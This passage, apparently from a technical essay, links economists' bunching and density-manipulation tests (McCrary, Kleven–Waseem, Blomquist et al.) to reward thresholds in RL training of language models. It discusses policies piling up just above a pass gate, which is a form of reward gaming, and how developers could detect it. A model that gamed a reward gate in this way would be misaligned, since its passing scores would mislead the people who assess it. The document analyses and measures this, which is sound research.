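Training may also stop long before the optimum. With the β of 0.04 from the first section and a bonus of 1, D/β is 25 and the ideal density ratio is about 72 billion, so almost no failing answers would remain to form the lower side of the jump. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a small language model on school mathematics problems with a β of 0.1, and its average success rate on test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent. Under the formula, the success rate on a question that started at 21 per cent would rise above 99.9 per cent. Part of the gap comes from questions the model never got right at the start, for which the theory predicts no improvement. Still, a modest jump in a real model's scores may mostly reflect how long it trained.

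Some developers use no KL penalty (β = 0), as in the experiments in *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026). *AGPO* (2026) compared three values and got the best results at zero, although performance declined after hundreds of training steps. *ReToolSQL* (2026) did better with a small penalty that faded out during training, because without one the model's answers lost much of their variety within 40 steps. In a simplified model of training with an unreliable checker, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that even a tiny β keeps the policy from ending up with only good answers or only bad ones.

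At a β of zero, D/β has no finite value. Every policy that always passes earns the same reward, whether its scores are all 0.70, all 1.0 or anything in between, so the shape above the gate depends on how training gets there. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that, under certain conditions, training on a pass/fail reward ends at the always-passing policy closest to the starting one. If the model can represent the filtered model, that is where training ends, and there is no hugging. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a different conclusion. In their analysis, the logarithm of the ratio between two equally rewarded outcomes changes at a rate of

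a × (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are their current probabilities and a is their reward minus the current average reward. While a is positive, the more common outcome pulls further ahead. If narrow passes are the most common kind of pass at the start, this could produce a pile just above the gate without any cost on higher scores.

The two results assume different updates. Shenfeld and colleagues treat each step as filtering out the failures and refitting the policy to what is left, while Sinha and colleagues follow the raw gradient for each outcome. The experiments don't settle which assumption is more accurate. Sinha and colleagues found that GRPO put most of its probability on one of several equally good regions of a grid. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, for the same performance, reinforcement learning moved models less far from their starting point than supervised training did. But in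 their small image-recognition test, supervised training on the closest possible solution preserved earlier skills even better than reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning had not fully reached that solution. The drift that Sinha and colleagues describe also slows as the pass rate approaches 100 per cent, because a shrinks towards zero.

Many versions of GRPO also divide each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. For a pass/fail bonus of D, the standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, so D cancels out and the size of the bonus doesn't affect the normalised rewards. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that normalised rewards stay the same however the developer scales the original ones.

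In Mroueh's analysis, this turns the log jump from D/β into

1/(β√(p(1 − p)))

where p is the pass rate of the policy from the previous round, separately for each prompt. The jump is smallest, at 2/β, when half the answers pass. It is more than twice as large when 5 or 95 per cent do. This can feed on itself. With a β of 1 and a reference pass rate of 30 per cent, the pass rate goes to 79, 83 and 86 per cent in successive rounds and keeps climbing towards 100. A bonus of 1 without the normalisation would take it to 54 per cent and leave it there.

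Mroueh assumes an exact KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that the penalty in the original GRPO behaves differently at convergence, so the final policy is no longer an exponential reweighting. In the same example, with very large groups, their analysis implies a final pass rate of about 74 per cent and a density ratio of about 6.6. A pass/fail reward still treats all passing answers alike, so the density jumps at the threshold without hugging it, but the size of the jump isn't exp(D/β). To restore the standard formula, a developer would have to use the exact KL penalty and stop dividing by the standard deviation.

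## How is the size of a bunching response measured?

To calculate an elasticity from bunching, researchers must estimate how many people would have been near the cutoff if the tax schedule didn't change there. They usually fit a smooth curve to the histogram on both sides of the cutoff and extend it through the region around the cutoff. Chetty and colleagues devised this method for kinks, and Kleven and Waseem adapted it to notches.

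### The polynomial method, step by step

In the earlier example of a notch, the tax rate on all income rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent at £100,000. The table contains invented tax records for this notch, in bins £2,000 wide. The economist starts with only the first two columns.

| Income | Taxpayers observed | Estimate without the notch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| £88,001 to £90,000 | 1,205 | 1,200 | +5 |
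| £90,001 to £92,000 | 1,085 | 1,080 | +5 |
| £92,001 to £94,000 | 1,048 | 1,060 | −12 |
| £94,001 to £96,000 | 1,042 | 1,040 | +2 |
| £96,001 to £98,000 | 1,120 | 1,020 | +100 |
| £98,001 to £100,000 | 2,200 | 1,100 | +1,100 |
| £100,001 to £102,000 | 500 | 980 | −480 |
| £102,001 to £104,000 | 600 | 960 | −360 |
| £104,001 to £106,000 | 700 | 940 | −240 |
| £106,001 to £108,000 | 800 | 920 | −120 |
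| £108,001 to £110,000 | 995 | 1,000 | −5 |
| £110,001 to £112,000 | 874 | 880 | −6 |
| £112,001 to £114,000 | 874 | 860 | +14 |
| £114,001 to £116,000 | 837 | 840 | −3 |

The economist first excludes the window of bins that the notch seems to have affected, here £96,001 to £108,000. They then fit a polynomial, a curve built from powers of income, to the remaining eight bins. A straight line is enough for this table. In work on Pakistani firms, Waseem used powers up to the fifth for most years and up to the seventh for one.

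The fit also needs a term for round numbers. Some people report an income of exactly £90,000 or £110,000 for no tax reason, and the notch is also at a round number, so some of the people at £100,000 would be there without it. Waseem describes this problem among self-employed Pakistanis, whose incomes clustered at multiples of 1,000 rupees and more heavily at multiples of 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000, with monthly incomes clustering in the same way. To correct for this, researchers measure the clusters at similar round numbers that aren't notches and assume that the cutoff would have had one of the same size. In the table, the best fit is a line that falls by 20 people per bin, plus 100 people in any bin that ends at a multiple of £10,000.

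The economist extends this fit across the window to get the third column and subtracts it from the second. The two bins below the cutoff have an excess mass of 1,200, and the four above it have a missing mass of 1,200.

The totals agree because the economist chooses the window to make them agree. The lower end is usually easy to see, since the pile at a notch tends to be sharp, but the upper end is harder to see because the missing mass tapers off. The economist therefore starts with the upper end close to the cutoff and moves it outwards, refitting the line each time, until the two totals match.

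| Upper end of window | Excess mass | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| £102,000 | 1,276 | 402 |
| £104,000 | 1,239 | 753 |
| £106,000 | 1,214 | 1,029 |
| £108,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

A kink leaves no missing mass to match, so Chetty and colleagues raise the curve to the right of the kink until the whole curve contains as many people as the data.

Economists usually estimate the margin of error with a bootstrap. They take the small differences between the line and the actual counts outside the window (+5, +5, −12 and so on), reassign them to bins at random, allowing repeats, and rerun the estimation on the new counts. The standard error is the spread of the results after many repetitions, which would be roughly ten people in this example. It reflects how closely the line fits outside the window, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the line is wrong inside the window, where the bunching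 is measured.

The last step is to convert the excess of 1,200 people into an elasticity. Without the notch, the first two bins above the cutoff would have held 980 and 960 people, so the excess would fill about the first £2,460. Without frictions, no elasticity could produce a response that small, because the dominated region alone is £2,857 wide. About 757 people are still in that region, compared with an estimated 1,391 without the notch, so frictions prevent about 54 per cent from responding. Dividing the excess by the 46 per cent who do respond gives about 2,630 people who would bunch without frictions. The marginal buncher would then come from £5,470 above the cutoff, which implies an elasticity of 0.03. If the marginal buncher instead came from the top of the window, at £108,000, the elasticity would be 0.07. These are Kleven and Waseem's lower and upper bounds.

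### Choices that change the answer

If the economist started the window at £98,000 instead of £96,000, the 100 extra people between those incomes would count as part of the distribution expected without bunching, and the excess would fall to 1,100. Leaving out the round-number term instead would raise the excess to about 1,244. Fitting a quadratic curve rather than a line would change it only slightly, to 1,211, because the counts outside the window lie close to a line.

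For a notch, the cutoff has to fall at the edge of a bin. A £4,000-wide bin running from £98,001 to £102,000 would combine the pile on one side of the cutoff with the hole on the other, and the measured excess would shrink by more than a third. For a kink, where the pile spreads to both sides, Waseem placed the cutoff at the centre of a bin. Narrow bins mostly avoid this problem if there are enough data. Kleven and Waseem's were 100 rupees wide.

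The window can matter far more than it does in the invented table. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the income at which married couples in the United States began to pay federal income tax in the 1960s. This was a kink where the marginal rate rose from zero to about 16 per cent. The paper estimated the elasticity using four windows.

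| Window around the kink | Saez's method | Polynomial method |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 either side | 0.088 | 0.156 |
| $2,000 either side | 0.157 | 0.247 |
| $3,000 either side | 0.335 | 0.378 |
| $4,000 either side | 0.390 | 0.454 |

Based on the histogram, Blomquist and colleagues thought the kink might have an effect outside the $2,000 window but not outside the $4,000 one. Widening the window from $2,000 to $4,000 nearly doubles the polynomial estimate.

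This difficulty arises when the pile is spread out, because some of the people who responded end up outside the window. There they raise the fitted curve, which reduces the measured excess. Anagol and colleagues simulated taxpayers who can choose only from scattered incomes, as in the model described earlier. In some versions the polynomial method underestimated the elasticity by as much as half. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals missed the true value in more than 90 per cent of simulations.

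Their alternative fits the shape of the whole pile, so it needs no window. It uses the elasticity and one "lumpiness" parameter, the average distance between the incomes a person can choose from. The pile's width determines the estimated lumpiness, and the number of people in it determines the estimated elasticity. For small South African businesses, this gave elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks, about twice the conventional estimates. The method also showed that firms with paid tax advisers hit the kink more precisely than firms without, a difference the conventional method misses because it reduces the pile to a single number. The simulations were a favourable test, though, because the simulated taxpayers had the kind of friction the new method assumes.

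### Two populations, one histogram

A deeper problem is that the data don't show where the bunchers would otherwise have been, and better curve fitting can't solve it. Suppose two populations with different elasticities face the kink from the earlier example, where the rate rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent only on income above £100,000.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0.25 | 0.5 |
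| Former incomes of the bunchers | £100,000 to £100,707 | £100,000 to £101,419 |
| People per £100 in that range | 50 | About 25 |
| People who bunch | 353 | 353 |

People in B respond twice as strongly, so the kink draws them from a range of incomes twice as wide. But that range had half as many people per pound, so the same number of people bunch at the kink in both populations. The kink changes nobody's income below £100,000, so the two income distributions can also be identical there.

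The two populations' incomes can also match above the kink. Someone observed at £109,230 would have earned about £110,000 without the kink if they belong to A, and about £110,780 if they belong to B. B's larger cuts produce exactly the same incomes as long as its former incomes were slightly higher. An economist with perfect records of everyone's income under this tax couldn't tell the populations apart.

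Blomquist and colleagues prove that, for any positive elasticity, some distribution of abilities exactly reproduces the observed distribution around a kink. That distribution of abilities can be as smooth as the observed one. They illustrate this with three populations whose elasticities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. They describe the size of the pile as one equation with two unknowns, the elasticity and the density of people who might bunch. The rest of the histogram doesn't help, because each candidate elasticity implies a different set of former incomes.

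If abilities vary smoothly, a pile still shows that people responded. The difficulty is in going from a response to its size.

Methods that do report a size must assume the shape of the missing density. Saez's formula is correct if the density follows a straight line across the bunching range, and the polynomial method assumes that a curve fitted elsewhere continues through that range. The usual defence is that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Blomquist and colleagues call this circular, since the length of the range depends on the elasticity the economist is trying to estimate.

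The objection holds if the density is unrestricted, but it is less damaging if there is some limit on how fast the density can change. That limit has to come from outside the data. Huang shows that under such a limit, the worst-case ambiguity shrinks in proportion to the kink. But smaller kinks attract fewer people, so random error grows. Halving a kink raises the random error by about 40 per cent, or doubles it if a fixed share of people would report the cutoff anyway, as they might at a round number.

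### Bounds instead of a single number

One reply is to report every elasticity consistent with a modest assumption about the missing density. Blomquist and colleagues do this for the 1960s kink by assuming that the density of abilities across the window stays between its heights at the two ends. The elasticity then lies between 0.036 and 0.144 with the $1,000 window, between 0 and 0.385 with the $2,000 window, and between 0 and 1.516 with the $4,000 window. The last range is too wide to be much use for setting a tax rate.

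*Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) limits how steep the density can be. In population B, the density is close to 50 people per £100 at both ends of the bunching range but has to average only 25 within it. Even with the gentlest slopes that make this possible, the density falls to zero and rises again within £1,419. In the invented tax records, the estimated number of people per bin changes by about 2 per cent from one £2,000 bin to the next. A limit that allowed slopes ten times as steep as that would still rule out B and keep the elasticity between 0.24 and 0.26.

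A limit loose enough to allow B would give no upper bound on the response. If the density can reach zero, it can stay there for any distance, so the marginal buncher could have come from anywhere. The critique therefore matters little in practice at a small kink in a smooth part of the distribution, unless there is a reason to expect a sudden dip there. It matters a great deal at the 1960s kink, where the pile is wide and the density rises steeply on both sides.

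Nobody can check the slope inside the range, so Bertanha and colleagues suggest starting with the steepest slope observed outside it as the limit, then plotting how the bounds change as the limit loosens. They also offer two methods that use personal characteristics to produce a single estimate. One of them, a Tobit model, treats a buncher's ability as known only to lie within a certain range, and uses the characteristics and an assumed family of distributions to infer how ability is distributed within that range.

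They tried these methods in the setting of Saez's original study, the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US payment to low-income workers. For self-employed married people, Saez's straight-line assumption gave an elasticity of 0.77, while the Tobit model gave 0.55. The lower bound was 0.48 under what they call a conservative slope limit. A standard formula for the best top tax rate gives 37 per cent for an elasticity of 0.77 and 48 per cent for 0.48. For unmarried self-employed people, the methods gave similar answers.

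These methods assume that bunchers are exactly at the cutoff. In real data, they are usually spread out near it, so economists would first have to remove the spread. Bertanha and colleagues say there is no agreed method for doing this.

Goff (2026), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, drops the assumption that everyone has the same elasticity. He defines the response as the average difference, among bunchers, between the income each would have if the lower tax rate applied throughout and the income each would have if the higher rate did. If the density of incomes falls past the cutoff, as it often does at high incomes, he can put a lower bound on this difference. There are then fewer people per pound of income further up, so a given number of bunchers must have come from a wider range of incomes than if the density were flat.

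To get an upper bound as well, Goff assumes that the distribution is "bi-log-concave", meaning that the logarithms of the share of people below each income and the share above it both bend downwards. This rules out some abrupt bumps and dips without requiring a particular curve. He also has to limit how much people's income ranking would change between the two tax rates.

Goff checked the shape assumption against 27 published bunching studies by extracting the data from their graphs. About two thirds included a comparison distribution, such as incomes in a year without the cutoff. The assumption looked right by eye in nearly all of these, but he found violations in a substantial minority with a formal test. The violations were often small and mostly involved quantities other than money. His method can also handle a spread-out pile, but the bounds get wider because the pile hides more of the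 distribution.

### What a notch adds

The size of the pile is no more informative about the elasticity at a notch than at a kink. Blomquist and colleagues show that a large pile at a notch could result from a high elasticity or from many people who would otherwise have incomes just above the cutoff.

But a notch also leaves a hole. In the frictionless model, the hole's upper end depends on the elasticity and the tax schedule, not on how many people there are. In the earlier example, it was £108,867 for an elasticity of 0.1 and £113,515 for 0.25. Bertanha and colleagues prove that an economist can work out the elasticity from where the hole ends, without using the pile or assuming anything about the shape of the ability distribution, provided there are people at every level of ability.

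In an earlier version of *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) point out that a clean hole doesn't appear in real data, and that the result depends on the model's particular utility function. In the invented records, the bins above the cutoff are thinned out but not empty, so there is no edge to measure.

Kleven and Waseem's approach works even when the hole is partly filled, because it uses the people left in the dominated region to correct the pile for frictions, as in the calculation above. In Pakistan, about 90 per cent of wage earners in dominated regions had not moved, so without frictions the piles would have been about ten times as big.

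This approach assumes that the distribution would have been smooth without the notch, that the bunchers came from a continuous range above the cutoff, and that frictions hold back the same share of people throughout that range. Waseem calls the last assumption considerably stronger than the other two, but he argues that kinks require an even stronger one, that there are no frictions at all. But smoothness alone doesn't determine the missing density at a notch either. The estimate still depends on the fitted curve, which has to span a wider gap at a notch than at a kink.

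### Observing people without the cutoff

Economists no longer have to assume the missing density if they can observe the same population under a different tax schedule. In their 2017 paper, Blomquist and colleagues prove that two schedules can identify the elasticity without any restriction on the distribution of abilities, provided that the distribution is the same under both and that people of at least one ability level face different marginal rates. Economists also have to compare the whole income distributions, because the piles alone aren't enough.

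Populations A and B show why this works. If the government abolished the kink, A would have 50 people per £100 just above £100,000 and B about 25, so their histograms would no longer match. Panel data, which follow the same people from year to year, help here because they let the economist check whether the population has changed.

Tax reforms in Pakistan have provided comparisons of this kind. Kleven and Waseem report that when a 2008 reform removed tax notches for wage earners, both the piles and the missing mass disappeared. Waseem studied firms whose cutoff first vanished and then moved. Firms paid 35 per cent of profits or 0.5 per cent of turnover, whichever was more, which put a kink at profits of 1.43 per cent of turnover. The excess there equalled the normal contents of 4.44 bins. When the government suspended the turnover tax in 2008, the excess fell to 0.02 bins. In 2010 the turnover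 tax was 1 per cent, which moved the kink to 2.86 per cent, and an excess of 2.05 bins appeared there.

The spike disappeared and another then appeared at the new kink, which is strong evidence that the tax caused the bunching. Any other change that affected firms' profits between those years would have to explain both events. Measuring the size of the response is harder, because the population in the year without the cutoff has to match the other year's in the exact range the bunchers came from. Goff's version of this check compares the two distributions outside the range that the cutoff distorts, and assumes that the relationship between them continues inside it.

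An AI developer can study the effect of a reward threshold by training a second copy of the model without it, whereas governments rarely remove a tax cutoff for research.

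## How does a density test show that a cutoff has been manipulated?

A density test assumes that the density would be continuous at the cutoff if nobody had responded to it. This is a weaker assumption than those of methods that need a second population without the cutoff or a fitted curve for the missing part of the distribution. The null hypothesis is that f₋, the height the density approaches from just below the cutoff, equals f₊, the height it approaches from just above. Researchers reject it if the estimated heights differ by more than chance would normally produce.

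### Counting on either side

The simplest density test compares the number of scores just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose 95 of a model's answers score within 0.02 of a gate at 0.70, with 60 at or above it and 35 below. If each answer this close to the gate were equally likely to land on either side, like a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 35 would occur only about 1.3 per cent of the time. At the usual 5 per cent level, this is evidence that the density of scores jumps at the gate. The counts give only a rough estimate of the jump's size, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for their ratio runs from roughly 1.1 to 2.6.

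In the Turkish elections from the first section, Cattaneo and colleagues counted 53 municipalities where the Islamic party won by up to two percentage points and 47 where it lost by up to two. A fair coin tossed 100 times would give a split at least this uneven 62 per cent of the time. They suggest repeating the count in windows of several widths, since the data don't show which width is right.

The coin-toss assumption fails if the density slopes. For a slope alone to produce a 60 to 35 split, the density would have to more than triple between 0.68 and 0.72, which is hard to believe. But if a gentle slope put 10 per cent more scores in the upper half of the window than in the lower half, a binomial test with 10,000 scores in the window would almost always indicate a jump that isn't there.

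Researchers use the same count to look for bias in published research. Gerber and Malhotra (2008) introduced the caliper test in *Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?*, which examined two political science journals. The test compares the number of results with z-scores just above 1.96 with the number just below. A z-score measures how many standard errors a result lies from zero, and 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level. An excess above the cutoff could come from selective reporting or from researchers trying different analyses until one passes (Replicability Index, *Caliper Test*). Selective reporting is closer to what training does to a policy's answers, because it removes results from below the cutoff rather than moving them across it.

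### McCrary's test

To allow for slopes, researchers have to estimate the height of the density at the cutoff, which histograms and standard kernel estimates do badly. A histogram bar gives only the average height over its bin. A kernel estimate replaces the bins with a moving window and measures the share of observations near each point. A window centred on the cutoff combines data from both sides, which smooths out the jump. If researchers use only the data on one side, half the window is empty and the estimate is about half the true height.

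Doubling the estimate corrects for the empty half but not for the slope. Suppose the density has no jump but rises by 2 per cent of its height at the cutoff for every 0.01 of score. The average height over the 0.05 above the cutoff is then 5 per cent too high, and the average over the 0.05 below is 5 per cent too low, so the comparison shows a false jump of about 10 per cent.

McCrary starts with a very fine histogram in which no bin crosses the cutoff. He then fits a straight line to the tops of the bars on each side, giving most weight to the nearest bars and none to those further away than a distance h, the bandwidth. The heights at which the two lines meet the cutoff are the estimates of f₊ and f₋. His statistic is the log difference between them:

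θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

A θ of zero means the density doesn't jump at the cutoff, and a θ of 0.54 means it is 1.7 times as high just above the cutoff as just below, as in the count of 60 to 35. For an ideally trained policy under a simple gate, θ equals D/β, where D is the gate's bonus and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

With n observations, the standard error of θ is approximately

√[(24/5) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)/(nh)]

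McCrary divides θ by this number and rejects continuity at the 5 per cent level if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

He tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives and on votes by its members. In the elections, from 1900 to 1990, θ was −0.06 with a standard error of 0.108. Candidates can hardly control whether they win by a handful of votes. In members' votes on bills and other matters from 1857 to 2004, θ was 0.52 with a standard error of 0.079, so the density of the share voting yes was about 1.7 times as high just above 50 per cent as just below. The gap was even larger in the raw histogram, where proposals were 2.6 times as likely to pass by one or two votes as to fail by one or two.

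### Fitting the cumulative distribution

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2019), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, avoid the histogram, and with it the choice of bin width. They use the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of observations at or below each value. Its slope is the density, because it climbs fastest where observations are most crowded. The test has five steps:

1. Split the data at the cutoff and compute the cumulative distribution separately on each side.
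2. Choose a bandwidth. A wide one uses more data, which reduces random error, but the fitted curve then has to match the data over a longer stretch, which adds bias. The software estimates both and picks the bandwidth that minimises the variance plus the squared bias.
3. Fit a quadratic curve to each cumulative distribution within the bandwidth and take its slope at the cutoff.
4. Multiply each slope by that side's share of the whole sample, so that both are densities for the full data.
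5. Refit with a cubic curve over the same bandwidth, subtract one density from the other and divide by the standard error.

The bandwidth that gives the best estimate leaves enough bias to make the test reject too often when there is no jump. Refitting with a cubic removes the largest part of that bias.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 scores are at or above the gate. Among those 400, the cumulative distribution starts with a slope of 5, meaning the first 0.01 of score contains about 5 per cent of them. Among the 600 below, it ends with a slope of 2.5. Multiplying each slope by its group's share of the scores gives densities of 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 just above the gate and 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 just below. If the difference of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.4, the test statistic is 1.25 and the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the density is continuous at the gate, even though the estimated density is 33 per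 cent higher just above it.

McCrary reduces bias by using a smaller bandwidth, for example half the one an automatic rule gives. In simulations with 50,000 observations and no jump, halving the bandwidth cut the average error in θ from 0.0064 to 0.0018 but increased the random spread from 0.035 to 0.051. He prefers to choose the bandwidth by eye, with the automatic rule as a guide. For the two House datasets, the rule gave bandwidths about four and six times as wide as the ones he used.

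Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma compared their density test with McCrary's on data from Head Start, an American preschool programme. In 1965 the federal government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for funding, using a poverty index based on the 1960 census. Counties could hardly have manipulated the index, and neither test found a jump in density at the cutoff. Cattaneo and his co-authors argue that McCrary's test loses power because it uses only 24 bins on each side, while theirs uses hundreds of counties. They probably exaggerate the loss, since each bin can summarise many counties. McCrary shows that the bin width hardly matters if the bandwidth is more than about ten times as large, and in this comparison it was over twenty times as large.

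The choice of test can change the conclusion. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, ran McCrary's test and the newer one with their default settings on 45 datasets from 36 political science publications. McCrary's test found a significant jump in 38 per cent of the datasets, while the newer test found one in 11 or 16 per cent, depending on the curve it fitted. Some of the extra jumps that McCrary's test found may be real, and others may come from default bandwidths that are too wide.

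### Scores in whole marks

These tests assume that scores can lie arbitrarily close to the cutoff. If a grader gives whole marks from 1 to 10 and the cutoff is 7, the nearest failing mark is a full point away. Frandsen (2017) offers a test for such cases in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*. Rosenman and Rajkumar (2019) suggest in *Optimized Partial Identification Bounds for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Manipulation* that this test may be preferable when there are only a moderate number of distinct values.

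Frandsen's test compares the count at the cutoff with the counts at the values on either side. If the three counts would form a straight line without manipulation, the middle count should be about a third of the total. Suppose the cutoff is 7, and 200 answers score 6, 280 score 7 and 220 score 8. A third of the 700 answers is about 233, which is 47 fewer than the 280 observed. Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 5,000 tries.

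A distribution can also curve without manipulation, so the user sets a limit, K, on the curvature. In Frandsen's code for the test, *Tests for Manipulation of Discrete Running Variable* (2020), a K of 0.1 allows the expected count at the cutoff to be up to 10 per cent above or below the average of its neighbours. The example still fails the test at 0.1 but passes at 0.25.

With only ten possible marks, an allowance of 0.25 is not excessive. If marks followed a bell curve centred on 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, there would be 25 per cent more 7s than the average of the 6s and 8s, even without a gate. Choosing an allowance is easier with finer scores, because neighbouring values then have more similar counts.

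Frandsen applied the test to vote counts in American elections on union representation. He found manipulation in close elections, which favoured employers when Republicans controlled the federal labour board and unions otherwise.

### Several graders

Some reward gates require an answer to reach a cutoff on each of several scores. The rubric reward in the first section, for example, falls to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5. *Manipulation Test for Multidimensional RDD* (Crippa, 2024) extends the density test to this case. A gate on a weighted average needs only the ordinary test, since the average is a single score.

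For each score, the researcher keeps only the observations that reach all the other cutoffs, so that this score alone decides whether they pass, and runs the Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma test on it. The researcher then squares the test statistics and adds them up. Under the null hypothesis, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per score.

With two graders, the combined test rejects at the 5 per cent level if the sum of the squared statistics exceeds 5.99. Statistics of 1.8 and 1.9 are each below 1.96, but their squares add up to 6.85, so the combined test rejects. The common Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent between the two tests, would not reject here because it needs one statistic to reach 2.24. Bonferroni does better when the whole jump is in one score. For example, it rejects with statistics of 2.3 and 0.1, but the combined test does not.

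Crippa lists 11 published studies with several cutoffs. Seven tested each score separately, three tested only the distance to the pass boundary, and one ran no test. Separate tests without a correction produce too many false alarms. With five graders and no manipulation, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one test indicates manipulation. The distance test can miss manipulation that does exist. Crippa simulated 2,000 observations in which some units raised one score to pass while others lowered another score to fail. However much manipulation there was, the distance test indicated it no more often than it would have with none, because the two movements cancelled out.

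### The smallest jump a test can find

A developer can use McCrary's standard error to estimate how much data the test needs. The table gives the smallest jump that the test would detect in four out of five samples, at the 5 per cent level and ignoring bias. The figures are for a density of 2 just below the gate, which means that about 2 per cent of all scores fall in a 0.01-wide interval there.

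| Scores in the sample | Bandwidth 0.025 | Bandwidth 0.05 | Bandwidth 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 175% | 111% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 29% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 9% | 6% |

With 1,000 scores, a researcher could easily miss a density that doubles at the gate. A wider bandwidth helps only if a straight line still fits the density over the wider range.

For this reason, a test that doesn't reject is poor evidence that the cutoff wasn't manipulated. McCrary's result for House elections is compatible with anything from a 24 per cent drop in the density at the cutoff to a 16 per cent rise. Fitzgerald points out that researchers using regression discontinuity usually hope not to reject, which gives them an incentive to use small samples and narrow bandwidths.

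Fitzgerald's alternative, an equivalence test, reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the largest ratio between the two heights they would consider negligible, such as 1.5. They call any jump negligible only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for θ lies entirely between −ln 1.5 and ln 1.5, or about −0.41 and 0.41. The House elections data pass this test because the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.12. But in more than 44 per cent of Fitzgerald's 45 datasets, McCrary's estimates could not rule out a 50 per cent jump. To get that failure rate below 5 per cent, researchers would have to call a 350 per cent jump negligible.

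With very large samples, a test can detect jumps too small to matter. With a million scores and a bandwidth of 0.05, McCrary's test would usually detect a jump of 3 per cent. A developer who can easily generate that many scores should therefore report θ and its confidence interval, not just whether the test rejected.

### What a jump reveals

A rejection shows that observations have sorted onto one side of the cutoff, but not how they got there. McCrary offers two explanations for the surplus of narrow wins in House votes. Members can see how their colleagues vote, so they can trade support, which changes the votes on a bill. Bills expected to pass narrowly may also be the most likely to reach the floor, which changes only which bills are in the data.

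Manipulation can also leave the density continuous. In another of McCrary's examples, teachers mark a test that decides who goes to summer school, and summer school helps half the students and harms the other half. The teachers fail some students who narrowly passed and would benefit, and pass an equal number who narrowly failed and would be harmed. The density has no jump, but the students on the two sides of the cutoff are no longer comparable. McCrary therefore expects the test to be informative only if people adjust their scores in one direction. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) sets out formal conditions under which the test can detect manipulation that would invalidate a comparison. Offsetting changes like the teachers' are less of a concern at a reward gate, because every answer earns a higher reward by passing than by failing, unless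 another part of the reward favours low scores.

A density test compares the density's height just below and just above the cutoff, so it doesn't measure how many observations the cutoff affected or how far they moved. Bunching estimation instead measures excess and missing mass over a range. Rosenman and Rajkumar use a density test to establish that manipulation occurred, then a bunching method to estimate how many people manipulated their scores. The second step needs stronger assumptions, including that the logarithm of the unmanipulated density is concave.

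For a reward gate, a developer can't use θ to distinguish threshold hugging from a higher pass rate. A smooth penalty on higher scores makes passing scores cluster near the gate without changing the height of the jump, so the developer has to compare the whole distribution above the gate with the reference policy's.

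## What have people and firms done at real cutoffs, and was it real or relabelled?

People and firms can respond to a cutoff by changing the thing it applies to, which is a real response, or by changing only the record of it, which is relabelling. For example, firms whose reported research budgets bunch just past a tax threshold may have hired more scientists, or they may have moved office costs into the research column of their accounts. A density test can detect the bunching, but both responses can produce the same histogram, so economists need a second measurement to tell them apart.

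### Who bunches at tax cutoffs

Saez searched US tax returns for bunching at kinks and found it only at the income where people start to owe income tax and at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, where the credit stops growing as earnings rise. Only self-employed people bunched at the credit's first kink.

Anyone who reports exactly enough income to reach that kink gets the largest net refund. Employees can't easily misreport their income to get there, because their employers also report their wages, whereas self-employed people mostly report their own earnings. Saez shows that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the pattern. If evasion is the right explanation, his elasticity estimate of 0.77 for self-employed married people reflects how they report income more than how much they work. But self-employed people can also change their hours more easily than most employees,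 so their bunching doesn't prove that they misreported anything.

Employees do respond to some kinks. Chetty and colleagues used Danish records from 1994 to 2001 that link workers to their employers. Tax reforms in those years changed workers' take-home share of an extra krone by 10 per cent or less, while moving between tax brackets changed it by up to 35 per cent. Larger kinks gave larger elasticities, whereas the elasticities should be similar if every worker could adjust freely. The difference makes sense if workers have to search for a new job to change their hours, and the search is worthwhile only when enough money is at stake.

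Kinks that applied to more workers also gave larger elasticities. Chetty and colleagues attribute this to firms offering jobs that pay just up to a kink when many workers want to earn that much. A worker can then end up at the kink without having looked for it. Chetty and colleagues estimate that if a tax change affected everyone and employers adjusted their jobs to it, the elasticity would be at least 0.34, about ten times what standard methods give for wage earners in the same data.

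Many people don't adjust their income even at a notch, where the stakes are larger. In Pakistan, most taxpayers in the dominated regions, where earning less would have raised their take-home pay, stayed there. Kleven and Waseem still conclude that notches are an inefficient way to tax, because they distort many incomes even when the underlying elasticity is modest.

### Research spending in China

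Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) could look for relabelling directly in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. They studied InnoCom, a programme that taxes a firm's profits at 15 per cent if its research spending reaches a set share of its sales. The normal rate was 33 per cent for Chinese-owned firms before 2008 and 25 per cent for all firms afterwards.

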